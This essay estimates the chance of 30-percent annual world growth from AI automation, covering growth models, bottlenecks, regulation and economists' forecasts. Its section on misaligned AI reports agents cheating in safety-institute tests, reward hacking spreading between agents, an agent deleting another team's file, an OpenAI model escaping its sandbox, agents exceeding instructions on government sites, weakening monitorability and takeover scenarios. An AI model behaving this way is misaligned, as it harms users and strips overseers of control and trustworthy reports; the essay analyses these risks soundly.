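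All these rates measure physical output, and Binder does not convert them into GDP. GDP could grow more slowly than the number of factories, because machinery, metals and buildings would become cheap.

A reader who shared Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a podcast interview with Binder, objected that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but provides very little evidence of how likely it is. The objection is fair, because the calculations show only what equipment could do if people chose to use it for growth.

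### The first few years

Today's economy is a poor starting point for such growth because it makes mostly consumer goods and services. Machinery accounts for 1.1 percent of American output, compared with 17 percent in the fastest-growing economy Binder models. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he models the transition from today's economy to that one without letting anyone's living standards fall. He uses energy production as the best single measure of the economy's size, partly because everything else requires energy.

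If people save half of output and construction delays average half a year, energy production takes 4.3 years to double and another 2.3 years to double again. Growth averages about 17 percent a year during the first doubling and 35 percent during the second. Full automation would therefore have to arrive several years before 2100 to produce explosive growth this century. That delay is small compared with the uncertainty about when full automation will arrive. If people save only 20 percent of output and there are no construction delays, the first doubling takes just under six years.

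*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives a much faster estimate. It calculates that a robot could earn back its cost in under six months, so the number of robots could double within months. It also cites duckweed, which doubles its mass in less than two days, as evidence that physical things can reproduce very quickly. But the payback calculation has the same weakness as Besiroglu's for chips, because each robot's work would be worth less as robots multiplied. Duckweed shows only that physics allows fast reproduction, and nobody knows how to build a factory that works the way duckweed does.

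### Why delays matter more at high growth rates

When the economy grows quickly, equipment that is still under construction makes up a larger share of all equipment. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model of delayed investment, if *τ* is the average delay and *g₀* is the growth rate without any delay, the actual growth rate *g* satisfies

*g*(1 + *gτ*) = *g₀*.

| Average delay | Growth if it would otherwise be 30% | Rate without delay needed to reach 30% |
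|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 24% | 39% |
| 3 years | 19% | 57% |
| 5 years | 16% | 75% |

When growth is an ordinary 3 percent a year, even a three-year delay lowers the rate by only about a quarter of a percentage point. Today's economy therefore provides little evidence of how much delays would slow explosive growth.

Denain and Rivière report that a new factory can take as little as six to nine months to build in China, and two years or more in most Western countries. The average delay between spending and completion is about half the construction time, by Binder's estimate, because builders don't pay for everything on the first day. For a factory that takes two years to build, the average delay would be one year, and growth would reach 30 percent only if it would otherwise be at least 39 percent. Delays of this length would slow an explosion in growth, but would prevent it only if growth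 without them were close to 30 percent. Power plants and chip factories often take longer to build, so they could slow growth more than robot factories.

### What has grown quickly before

China is the best example of a large economy expanding its physical base quickly. Erdil and Besiroglu cite its sustained growth of about 10 percent a year, and about 15 percent in single years. They argue that AI would only have to double the higher figure to reach 30 percent, and could help build things faster.

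China's record shows that people can build factories, roads and power plants at this pace for decades, but it doesn't show that machines could do so three times as fast. China could buy machinery from richer countries, copy their methods and sell them its products, while the world as a whole has no richer economy to buy from, copy or sell to. But China also had to find and train workers for every new factory, whereas a fully automated economy could make its own workers and at first could grow just by copying existing factories.

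Single industries have grown much faster than 30 percent a year. Denain and Rivière found that American production of fighter planes grew 2.8-fold a year during the Second World War, up from 1.25-fold a year before the war. But the United States achieved this partly by converting car factories, and an entire economy can't expand by taking factories from other industries.

Companies made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and output was doubling every six months. But most buyers wanted them for research or marketing, so this pace may not last. Output of robotic arms, a much older product, doubles only every eight years. The tightest constraint on humanoid production is the supply of precision gears for the robots' joints. Current supply would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year if all the gears went to them.

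Denain and Rivière also consider what would happen if demand surged at the end of 2027 because robots had learned to do most manual work. They think production could plausibly reach 5 to 10 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. If it reached 10 million and then doubled every year, the total number built would pass a billion around 2036. A shortage of robots would therefore not delay explosive growth for long once robots could do the work, though doubling production every year would require enough metal, gears and electricity.

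Computing has grown even faster, with the world's stock of AI chips doubling about every seven months. Part of this growth comes from switching existing chip factories to AI chips, which cannot continue indefinitely. A commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion* argued that advanced chipmaking could become the main bottleneck because it is complex and new capacity takes a long time to build. Binder replied that chips make up a small share of the equipment an automated economy needs, but acknowledged that he hadn't studied the industry in detail. Even if the share is small, a shortage of an essential input can hold back everything else.

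Electricity supply is growing far more slowly than 30 percent a year. Nachtrieb and Smith report that over the past five years, the power demand of data centers has risen by about 16 percent a year, while the world's total electricity use has grown by about 3 percent. Data centers used only 1.5 percent of the total in 2024, so their growth added about a quarter of a percentage point to the growth in total use. An economy growing at 30 percent a year would need new power plants for all its other activities as well as for its computers.

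### The chance of an unknown bottleneck

The economy might also run into a bottleneck that nobody has identified. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate the chance of this from history. Economic growth has sped up by about 1.5 orders of magnitude, or roughly 30-fold, since early farming. In their account, one new bottleneck appeared in that time, when population stopped growing in step with output. They ask how likely another is to appear before growth speeds up by one more order of magnitude, from about 3 percent to 30 percent a year.

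They use a formula from Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*. Laplace's original rule estimates the chance of success in the next trial from the number of past trials and successes. It gives inconsistent answers when there are no natural trials to count, because the result depends on whether one counts days, years or decades. Sevilla and Erdil's version avoids this. If *S* events occurred over a period *T*, the chance that none will occur over a further period *t* is

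(1 + *t*/*T*)^(−*S*).

Erdil and Besiroglu measure the periods in orders of magnitude of growth instead of years. With *S* = 1, *T* = 1.5 and *t* = 1, the chance of a new bottleneck is 40 percent.

This estimate rests on a single event. Sevilla and Erdil recommend an exponent of *S* if researchers chose the observation period to begin with the first event, and *S* + 1 if they fixed the period in advance. Using *S* + 1 would raise the estimate from 40 to 64 percent, and it isn't obvious which exponent applies here. The growth data are also poor. Roodman's series implies a rise of about 1.9 orders of magnitude since 10,000 BCE, which would lower the estimate to 34 percent. Using only the data since 1500, which are more reliable, would raise it to about 49 percent.

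The rule may also be too pessimistic. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* argues that the original rule typically overestimates the chance of unprecedented events, because it gives them even odds in the first period. Sevilla and Erdil acknowledge that their version has a similar weakness when there is little evidence. With only one past bottleneck, the result depends heavily on the starting assumption.

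A new bottleneck might slow growth only after growth has reached 30 percent a year, or people might find a way around the bottleneck. Erdil and Besiroglu add that growth could still accelerate if returns to scale on the inputs that can be accumulated were as low as 0.68, and that cheap digital workers could produce a burst of explosive growth even without acceleration. They conclude that a shortage of inputs such as land, energy and equipment is unlikely to prevent explosive growth, where "unlikely" means a probability of 10 to 33 percent.

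If full automation arrives at least a few decades before 2100, a 20 percent chance that energy, land or machinery would grow too slowly to allow 30 percent annual growth seems reasonable. The known limits on land and energy are too distant to justify a much higher figure. A much lower figure would be hard to defend because growth in Binder's model falls below 30 percent under some ordinary assumptions about electricity and saving, unless technology also improves.

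## Whether governments would slow or stop it

Governments might prevent explosive growth even if land, energy and machinery could grow fast enough to support it. Erdil and Besiroglu judge it unlikely (10 to 33 percent) that regulation would prevent explosive growth. They say regulation could do this by limiting large training runs, banning the use of AI for certain work, or imposing strict intellectual property laws. Barriers to building data centers and power plants could also prevent it.

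A rule that only postpones full automation would probably not prevent a year of 30 percent growth this century. If full automation has a 70 percent chance of becoming possible by 2070 and an 80 percent chance by 2100, a worldwide ban that delayed it by 30 years would lower the chance of having it by 2100 only from 80 to 70 percent. Growth might be faster after the ban, because computing would have become cheaper. To prevent explosive growth, rules would have to spread automation over so many decades that growth never reached 30 percent in a year, or permanently reserve enough essential tasks for people.

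### Limits on training and data

Large training runs are hard to hide. A run of 10^27 operations, the scale Erdil and Besiroglu suggest regulators could police for some time, would take about 80,000 Nvidia H100 chips three months. But better algorithms steadily reduce the computation needed for a given result. The table shows how long a fixed limit on computation would delay AI that at first needed more than the limit allowed.

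| Computation needed at first | Need halves every 9 months | Every 16 months | Every 8 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times the limit | 5 years | 9 years | 53 years |
| 10,000 times the limit | 10 years | 18 years | 106 years |
| 1 million times the limit | 15 years | 27 years | 159 years |

The first two rates are estimates that Erdil and Besiroglu cite. The third is an extreme case based on Hans Gundlach and colleagues' finding that improvements that did not depend on training at larger scale made algorithms only 2.6 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. If a limit stopped researchers from working at larger scales, algorithms might improve much more slowly than they have so far. A fixed limit could then last for decades, longer than Erdil and Besiroglu's argument implies.

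Enforcement would still get harder. At the chip prices they used, a run of 10^27 operations would cost about $400 million. If the price of computing kept halving every 2.5 years, the same run would cost $25 million after ten years and less than $2 million after twenty, and many more organizations could afford it. Erdil and Besiroglu add that a human brain learns with little energy and data, so the requirements could in principle fall until only worldwide surveillance could enforce a limit. Published models would also make enforcement harder, because developers lose control of a model once they release its weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, as Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*.

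Copyright law has so far raised the price of training data without cutting off the supply. In 2025 a federal judge ruled that Anthropic could legally train AI on books it had bought, and the company agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion for books it had copied from pirate sites. Erdil and Besiroglu warn that a much broader reading of copyright law could make AI unprofitable. Privacy law might matter more in the long run. If AI has to learn nursing from records of nurses at work, a ban on making those records could prevent AI from automating nursing for as long as the ban lasted.

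### Work that the law keeps human

Governments could also let companies build any AI they like but require people to do or approve certain work, for example in hospitals and courtrooms. Such laws can last for decades. New Jersey has barred drivers from pumping their own gas since 1949.

The gas station law has survived partly because it costs each driver so little, but to hold growth below 30 percent, governments would have to reserve a large share of the economy for people. If a quarter of all tasks had to be done by people, displaced workers couldn't move into those tasks, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks were 0.3, output would rise only 1.8-fold no matter how good AI became. Requiring a person to sign off on AI's work would limit output much less, unless checking the work took nearly as long as doing it.

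The cost of these laws would grow as AI improved, because patients would still be paying for human doctors while almost everything else became cheap. That would increase the pressure to repeal them. But people in the protected jobs, who could vote, would also have more to lose, since other work might pay very little. Even if automation made a country much richer overall, most of its voters might not expect to share in the gain.

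### Permits for data centers and power plants

Slow permits can hold back growth more than a one-time ban because they delay every new round of investment. An economy that would grow 39 percent a year without delays would grow 30 percent with an average delay of one year. If permit rules raised the average delay to three years, growth would fall to 23 percent, and at five years it would fall to 20 percent. Growth would stay at the lower rate until governments changed the rules or the economy became more productive.

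### How many countries would have to agree

Erdil and Besiroglu argue that to prevent growth this fast, restrictions on AI would have to cover most of the world and last for decades. A simple calculation supports them. Suppose some countries automate freely and grow 40 percent a year while the rest restrict AI and grow 3 percent. The faster-growing countries' share of world output rises every year, and world growth passes 30 percent once that share reaches 73 percent.

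| Countries that automate freely, as a share of world output at the start | Years until world growth passes 30% |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3 |
| 25% | 7 |
| 10% | 10 |
| 1% | 18 |

The United States alone produces about a quarter of world output. The last row is much less realistic, because a small country would have to grow more than 400-fold using only its own land and whatever chips and minerals others would sell it. The result also depends on the countries that did not restrict AI growing at well above 30 percent a year. If they grew at exactly 30 percent, world growth would never quite reach that rate.

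Countries that restricted AI would also see how much growth they were giving up. If two economies started at the same size, after five years the one growing 30 percent a year would be 3.2 times as large as the one growing 3 percent. Erdil and Besiroglu expect this gap, along with the military value of AI, to make restrictions hard to sustain. They therefore think governments will treat AI less like nuclear power than like nuclear weapons, which treaties have only partly kept from spreading.

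Nuclear arms control has helped limit the spread of nuclear weapons, and eighty years after Hiroshima only nine countries have them. But those nine include the United States and China and together produce more than half of world output. If only these countries automated their economies without restriction, world growth could still become explosive within a few years.

### Nuclear power and modified crops

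Several rich democracies have held back useful technologies for decades without any treaty. American regulators approved no new reactor construction between 1978 and 2012. Italy closed its last reactors in 1990 after a referendum, and Germany closed its last in 2023. Nuclear power's share of the world's electricity has fallen from about 17 percent in the mid-1990s to about 9 percent. The high cost of reactors and slowing demand for electricity contributed to the decline, along with regulation.

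The European Union approved no new genetically modified crops between 1998 and 2004, and it still allows its farmers to grow only one, a type of maize. By 2019, farmers elsewhere were growing modified crops on about 190 million hectares, more than a tenth of the world's cropland.

Restrictions on nuclear power and genetically modified crops have not been worldwide. France gets about two thirds of its electricity from reactors, China is building many more, and European livestock eat imported modified soy. The countries that held back gave up fairly little, because they could burn gas or grow ordinary maize at a somewhat higher cost. Giving up AI workers would cost far more. Still, both cases are evidence that voters can keep a restriction in place for decades after most experts have judged the technology safe.

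### Britain's export bans

Erdil and Besiroglu's main historical example is Britain's attempt to keep the Industrial Revolution to itself. *Damming the Flood* (Jeremy, 1977) lists laws, starting in 1695, that eventually covered equipment for making textiles, metal goods, paper, glass, pottery and leather. Some also penalized anyone who shipped models or plans of certain machines abroad, according to an official notice in The Gazette. Skilled workers could not legally emigrate until the mid-1820s, and the ban on exporting machinery lasted until 1843.

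The bans failed. Smugglers loaded heavy machinery at major ports and could buy insurance against getting caught, according to *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, a blog post about Jeremy's research. Workers got out by lying to officials or leaving secretly. In an 1826 debate, recorded in UK Parliament's *Exportation of Machinery*, one member complained that the export ban was driving skilled machine-makers abroad because they could not fill foreign orders from Britain.

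This is good evidence that one country can't easily keep a valuable technology from other countries. It is weaker evidence about whether governments can restrain a technology at home, because Britain never tried to stop its own factories from using the machines. Modern states also enforce their laws better, and, as the blog post points out, chipmaking equipment is far harder to copy than a spinning jenny.

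Erdil and Besiroglu add that they know of no compelling evidence that governments could have substantially dampened past industrial transformations. But looking only at past transformations biases the evidence toward that conclusion, because it leaves out any technology that governments suppressed before it could cause one.

### What governments did in 2026

In its most forceful intervention of the year, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 12, three days after their release. It acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government let more than 100 American companies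 and agencies use Mythos again from June 26, and lifted the controls on June 30, 18 days after imposing them.

The order restricted access to two models and did not limit training. But Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that it also applied to Anthropic's foreign employees. A much longer order could therefore have slowed the company's research.

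OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 on June 26 at the government's request, and the government cleared a broad release 12 days later. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress) argues that the government now licenses advanced models in practice, although an executive order of June 2 disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing" requirement. That order set up a voluntary review of up to 30 days before release, down from 90 in an earlier draft, according to *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*. The rules for the review were still secret in October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026).

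A 30-day review would have almost no effect on growth over a century. It would delay each release by a month, but the delays wouldn't accumulate unless developers had to release one model before training the next. A licensing system could have a much larger effect if a later government used it to refuse approval.

Other national and international measures were weaker still. On September 29 six companies signed a White House accord promising internal controls, internal checks, outside audits and board oversight. The accord creates no legal requirements (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In December the companies agreed to hire auditors by the end of the year, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

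The European Union's AI Act is the nearest thing to a broad law on human oversight. It requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. In July the EU postponed these requirements by 12 to 16 months, to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, *The National Law Review*, July). Once they apply, they will regulate how companies use such systems but won't reserve the work for people.

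The United States and China, whose agreement would matter most, have only begun to talk. After the two presidents met in November, Trump said they agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, December 2026). Neither government announced limits on AI training or civilian uses of AI.

Local opposition to data centers grew quickly in 2026. American localities had passed 28 measures regulating or pausing them by December 2025 and nearly 600 a year later (Lansing 2026, *Can California Pass A Data Center Moratorium?*). On July 14 New York became the first state to pause permits for large data centers. The pause covers sites that draw at least 50 megawatts and can last up to a year (Jackson and Bernard 2026, *How to Use Your Community's Data Center Moratorium*). By December a bill with stricter rules was on its way to the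 governor (Dalban 2026, *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far*). Other states' leaders have hesitated to follow New York (Aton 2026, *Coming to a county near you*).

These pauses apply to new construction, and companies can build elsewhere. Their rapid spread matters more than their present effect, because they spread while AI had barely changed most people's working lives. Voters might resist far more strongly if AI threatened their jobs and robot factories were built across the countryside.

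Erdil's 2025 estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that worldwide restrictions would keep growth below the threshold is therefore reasonable. If full automation becomes possible at least a few decades before 2100, about 15 percent fits the evidence. The chance would be higher if automation came late in the century, when even a temporary ban could last past 2100, or if a serious accident turned both the US and Chinese governments against AI.

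## Whether unreliable or misaligned AI would limit its use

Businesses might hold AI back without any law if they couldn't rely on it. Alignment is the problem of getting AI to do what its developers and users intend. An AI system that rigs a program's tests instead of fixing the program is misaligned in a small way, and one that seizes power is misaligned in a large way. Failures of alignment could keep growth below 30 percent in three ways:

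1. Firms decline to use AI systems they can't trust.
2. People keep the important decisions, and the economy can grow only as fast as they can make them.
3. A catastrophe destroys much of the economy or ends human control of it.

The probability of full automation already accounts for part of this problem, because AI that is too unreliable to do a nurse's job can't automate it, even if it scores well on tests. The remaining risks are that people don't dare to use AI that could do the work, or that AI does the work and then causes a disaster.

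### A quarter of tasks

Erdil and Besiroglu treat the first two routes as a limit on the share of tasks that AI performs. They give the example of language models citing papers that don't exist. If developers can't fix this, people will have to check any work in which facts matter. Developers might also deliberately make AI less independent and leave decisions to people. Erdil and Besiroglu find it quite plausible that alignment problems would block explosive growth if people kept 25 percent of tasks and the elasticity of substitution between tasks was one third.

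Elsewhere in the paper, they use the same two values to test whether a taste for human-made goods could block explosive growth. They conclude that output would rise about eightfold, which would be enough for explosive growth if it took less than a decade. They don't explain why the two conclusions differ, but the speed of the rise can account for it, because the same rise spread over two decades would keep growth well below 30 percent a year. Distrust would probably slow the spread of AI, because firms would hand over one duty at a time as they gained experience, whereas a taste for human-made goods wouldn't slow its spread through the rest of the economy.

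The eightfold rise also depends on displaced workers moving into the remaining jobs, but few people could supervise AI in medicine or engineering at short notice. If nobody moved, output would only double, and it would have to double within about three years for the growth to be explosive.

Few people might be needed to make the decisions left to humans, since approving a large power plant doesn't take ten times as long as approving one a tenth the size. After a decade of 30 percent annual growth, the economy would be about 14 times as large, and the same number of managers could still run it if each decision covered 14 times as much output. But they would have to trust AI with the details they no longer had time to see.

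Erdil and Besiroglu judge it unlikely (10 to 33 percent) that alignment problems would block explosive growth.

### How often agents cheat

Current AI agents sometimes cheat, meaning they reach a goal in a way that breaks the rules or goes against the user's intentions. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in every model the institute checked. Agents in the tests had to find a hidden string of characters by hacking a simulated computer system within set limits. Five models from OpenAI and Anthropic tried to cheat in 7.8 to 14.1 percent of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. These are minimum figures, because the AI monitor that looked for cheating may have missed some.

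More capable models did not cheat consistently more or less often. AISI concludes that the rate depends heavily on how developers train a model. Results from the security company Gray Swan support this. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, across 25 scenarios and 20 models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates from 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one case, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

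Even an agent that cheats in only 0.8 percent of runs has a 55 percent chance of cheating at least once in a project of 100 runs, if the runs are independent. But cheating can spread from one agent to another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. When agents saw that a teammate had cheated and that the work had been accepted, 94 percent of them cheated too. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 percent still cheated. A company that runs thousands of agents together could therefore face many failures at once, which are harder to insure against than scattered ones.

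Oversight is also getting harder. Developers often use a second AI model to monitor an agent's actions and written reasoning and stop it before it does harm. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. If the trend continues, firms will have to pay for more human checking or accept more risk.

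### Why firms use agents anyway

These problems have not stopped firms from giving agents longer tasks and more autonomy, because an unreliable agent can still save money. Suppose an agent does a job for $10 that a person would do for $100. Using the agent saves money as long as its failure rate times the average cost of a failure is below $90. If the agent fails 8 percent of the time, it is worth using when the average failure costs less than $1,125. At a failure rate of 0.8 percent, the limit is $11,250. Firms can therefore use unreliable agents for low-stakes work now and move to riskier work as the agents improve.

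Most failures seem to do little harm. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about misbehaving agents. An AI classifier rated the harm as negligible or minor in 79 percent of them and severe in 3.4 percent. Nobody has verified the complaints, and we can't calculate how often agents fail from them because we don't know how many tasks went well.

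A company that bears only half the cost of its AI agents' failures will tolerate failures twice as expensive. Catalini and colleagues expect this to matter most for work that is cheap to automate but too costly to check, which they call the "Runaway Risk Zone".

The strongest limit so far has come from a developer, OpenAI. In the summer of 2026 it paused its most advanced training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath 2026). It paused again in September, hours after disclosing that it was reviewing cases in which its agents had exceeded their instructions on US government websites. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon 2026) reports that the company expects to need further pauses.

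The September pause applied only to OpenAI's internal development. ChatGPT and the company's service for other businesses kept running, according to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). Earlier that month, OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan because heavy use of its Astra model was straining its computing capacity, as Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*.

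Firms could pause their use of AI for longer if it began to do them serious harm. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that slowing down would then be in each firm's own interest and wouldn't require global coordination. This would limit AI use more effectively than regulation, because no country would gain by refusing to slow down.

Misalignment would limit AI's use only if the failures showed up early. Many researchers worry that a misaligned AI system would behave well until it was powerful enough to do otherwise. Erdil and Besiroglu think the evidence is too weak to take this for granted. If those researchers are right, misalignment wouldn't stop firms from automating the economy, and the harm would come later.

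### Growth that harms people

Misaligned AI could raise measured output while making people worse off, as in the "Hollow Economy" that Catalini and colleagues warn of. They think developers can't align AI permanently, because alignment decays unless people's ability to steer AI keeps up with its capabilities.

Sabotage and cyberattacks, by contrast, would lower output. Moll and Imas list the absence of destructive AI-driven cyber incidents as one condition for double-digit growth. Attacks that destroyed a tenth of all capital every year would act like extra wear and tear, cutting growth from, say, 35 percent to 25 percent. In an economy with the same ratio of capital to output as the United States, the capital destroyed each year would be worth about a third of annual output, so attacks would have to be enormous and continual to slow growth this much.

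A single disaster might only delay explosive growth. Suppose a disaster halves world output, and the economy then grows 35 percent a year. Output passes its old peak in the third year, and growth counts as explosive in the fourth. The disaster would prevent explosive growth only if people gave up the technology or too little time remained before 2100.

A takeover, in which AI systems end human control, is harder to classify. Erdil and Besiroglu's definition refers to output as statistical agencies would measure it under conditions at least as good as those in today's rich countries. Such agencies would probably not survive a takeover, so on a strict reading no later growth would count, however much the AI systems produced. On a looser reading, GWP could include what AI systems bought from one another. But if one system controlled everything, it might not use markets, and then there would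 be no prices for adding up its output.

Whether an AI takeover would prevent explosive growth depends more on when it happens than on how the question is worded. In Binder's model, a newly automated economy grows about 17 percent a year for roughly four years before its growth passes 30 percent. A takeover during those years would prevent explosive growth on the strict reading, but a later one would come after growth had already passed 30 percent.

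### How much risk a society would accept

People might also slow AI down deliberately. Charles Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, calculates how much risk of human extinction would be worth accepting for faster growth. The details here follow the working paper, Jones (2023), *The A.I. Dilemma*. Using AI raises consumption per person at a rate *g*, but each year of use also brings a probability *δ* that everyone dies. Another year is worth the risk as long as

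*δ* × *v* ≤ *g*,

where *v* is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. For Americans *v* is about 6, since a year of life is worth around $250,000 and average consumption is around $40,000. It rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and less need of extra money.

Jones uses an example in which AI brings 10 percent annual growth and a 1 percent annual risk of extinction, so it is worth using until *v* reaches 10. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, that takes 40 years, during which consumption rises 55-fold and the chance of extinction is one in three. If extra consumption loses its value faster, with a risk-aversion coefficient *γ* of 2, society should stop after four and a half years, when the total risk has reached 4 percent. If the annual risk is 2 percent, society should not start using AI in either case.

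By the same formula, AI that brings 30 percent growth is worth using at first if the annual risk is below 5 percent. With a *γ* of 2 and an annual risk of 1 percent, society should keep using it for about five years. Even a fairly cautious society might therefore choose several years of explosive growth, which is more than the one year the definition requires.

Jones's second model treats extinction as a one-time risk when people adopt AI. The table shows the highest risk worth taking. The column for 30 percent growth follows from the paper's formula but does not appear in the paper.

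| Risk aversion (*γ*) | 10% growth | 30% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and lifespans double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 63% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 6.3% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

With a *γ* of 2, infinite consumption would make a year of life only a sixth better than it is for the average American now. Raising growth from 10 to 30 percent therefore justifies little extra risk of death. Longer lives justify much more, because they offset that risk directly.

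These limits assume that nobody can make AI safer by waiting. Jones notes that a delay may be best while the risk can still be reduced, since it would only postpone gains that extinction would end. The main drawback is that some people would die before AI could extend their lives, about a tenth of the population over ten years at the model's death rate. In *The AI Dilemma*, an extension of Jones's work, TomHoulden (2024) added the option of a pause, and corrected code from 2025 shows that pausing is best in some cases. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) finds that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year to reduce the risk is justified in most scenarios, even if future generations are given no weight.

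Jones's models have a single planner who weighs everyone's interests, but real companies and governments compete, and each gains from going ahead while others share the risk. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have called for a slowdown, yet Condon reports that Trump said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". The models are therefore better evidence that a slowdown could be wise than that one will happen. A slowdown would also have to last for decades to rule out explosive growth this century.

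If full automation becomes possible at least a few decades before 2100, a 15 percent chance that alignment problems would prevent explosive growth seems reasonable. About 10 points are for distrust that lasts for decades, which seems unlikely because firms already use agents that cheat and OpenAI has brought the rate below 1 percent on Gray Swan's test. The other 5 points are for a catastrophe before growth reaches 30 percent. This is a rough guess, and anyone who expects a takeover soon after AI can replace people should put the chance much higher.

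## What forecasters, bets and interest rates imply

Few published forecasts address whether the world economy will ever grow 30 percent in a year. Most cover only the United States and end by 2050. They are still a useful check on the growth models, because some of them predict growth if AI became extremely capable.

### What economists expect from very capable AI

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026 for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the same title. Superforecasters are people with a record of unusual accuracy in forecasting contests.

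The survey described three levels that AI might reach by 2030. At the "rapid" level, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory. AI counted as having an ability only if it was as cheap and reliable as people. This level is close to full automation, although the survey reminded forecasters that regulation, social norms or technical difficulties could keep companies from using such AI.

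On average, the economists gave rapid progress by 2030 a 14 percent chance and slower but still significant progress 47 percent. Across all possibilities, the median economist expected American growth of 2.5 percent a year. If progress was rapid, the median economist expected growth of 3.5 percent a year in 2045 to 2049, with an 80 percent chance of between 1 and 7 percent. The AI experts forecast 5.3 percent.

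These figures are hard to reconcile with Erdil and Besiroglu's view that explosive growth is about as likely as not once AI can do nearly all tasks. The economists gave only about a 10 percent chance that the American economy would be growing by more than 7 percent a year at least 15 years after AI had come close to that ability.

The survey doesn't rule out explosive growth, however. Forecasters predicted average growth over five years in one country, so growth could pass 30 percent in the 2030s and slow down before 2045, or speed up after 2050. Karger and colleagues also capped growth at 10 percent when they pooled the forecasters' probability distributions, so an economist's 5 percent chance of 30 percent growth looks the same in the pooled results as a 5 percent chance of 10 percent growth.

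In their written explanations, the economists mostly gave reasons to expect delay, such as the decades that electricity and computers took to raise productivity, shortages of energy and chips, an aging population and trade wars. Several doubted that a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth, because none ever has. These reasons explain a low forecast for 2030 better than one for the late 2040s.

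Some respondents thought growth might suffer in the rapid scenario because many people would leave the workforce. This reason seems mistaken. Growth would suffer if many people stopped working today, but output would not fall if they stopped because AI did their jobs more cheaply.

The survey is a good reason to be less confident in the growth models, since many of the economists study AI or technological change and still don't expect what the models predict. It is a weaker reason to give explosive growth this century a very low probability, because nobody asked the economists about that.

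### Whether the disagreement is about AI or about the economy

Karger and colleagues found that most of the experts' disagreement about long-run growth came from different views of what very capable AI would do to the economy. They asked each forecaster how likely each level of AI was and how fast the economy would grow at each level, so they could separate disagreement about AI progress from disagreement about its effects. Tom Cunningham, an economist, has argued instead that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about how fast AI will improve.

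The median economist forecasts growth of 2.5 percent, and only 3.5 percent if AI progress is rapid.

*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists 14 estimates of how much AI will add to annual growth, ranging from 0.07 to 30 percentage points. Twelve are below 3 points. The other two are 18 points, from Korinek and Suh's baseline scenario, and 30 points, from Epoch AI's GATE model. Both estimates assume that AI eventually learns to do every task. The estimates therefore depend heavily on assumptions about what AI can do.

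*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a survey by Anthropic, found that 39 percent of American adults and 91 percent of Anthropic's staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. In Anthropic's economic model, the median answers implied American growth in 2030 of 5.4 percent for the public and 17.1 percent for the staff, according to *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the study.

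This method can't show whether people disagree about the economy, because the same model turns everyone's answers into growth estimates. Even so, views about how much time AI saves contributed more to the gap than views about how capable AI will become.

Economic modelers get explosive growth when they assume full automation, but most economists don't expect it even when asked in a survey to imagine something close to full automation. Both findings can be true, so better AI alone probably wouldn't end the disagreement. The economists would also have to change their minds about how quickly businesses will adopt AI and how much the remaining bottlenecks will matter.

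### How well forecasters have predicted AI

Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked experts and superforecasters about long-term dangers to humanity and some nearer events. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked their answers to 38 questions settled by mid-2025. The two groups were about equally accurate overall, and both expected AI to progress more slowly than it did.

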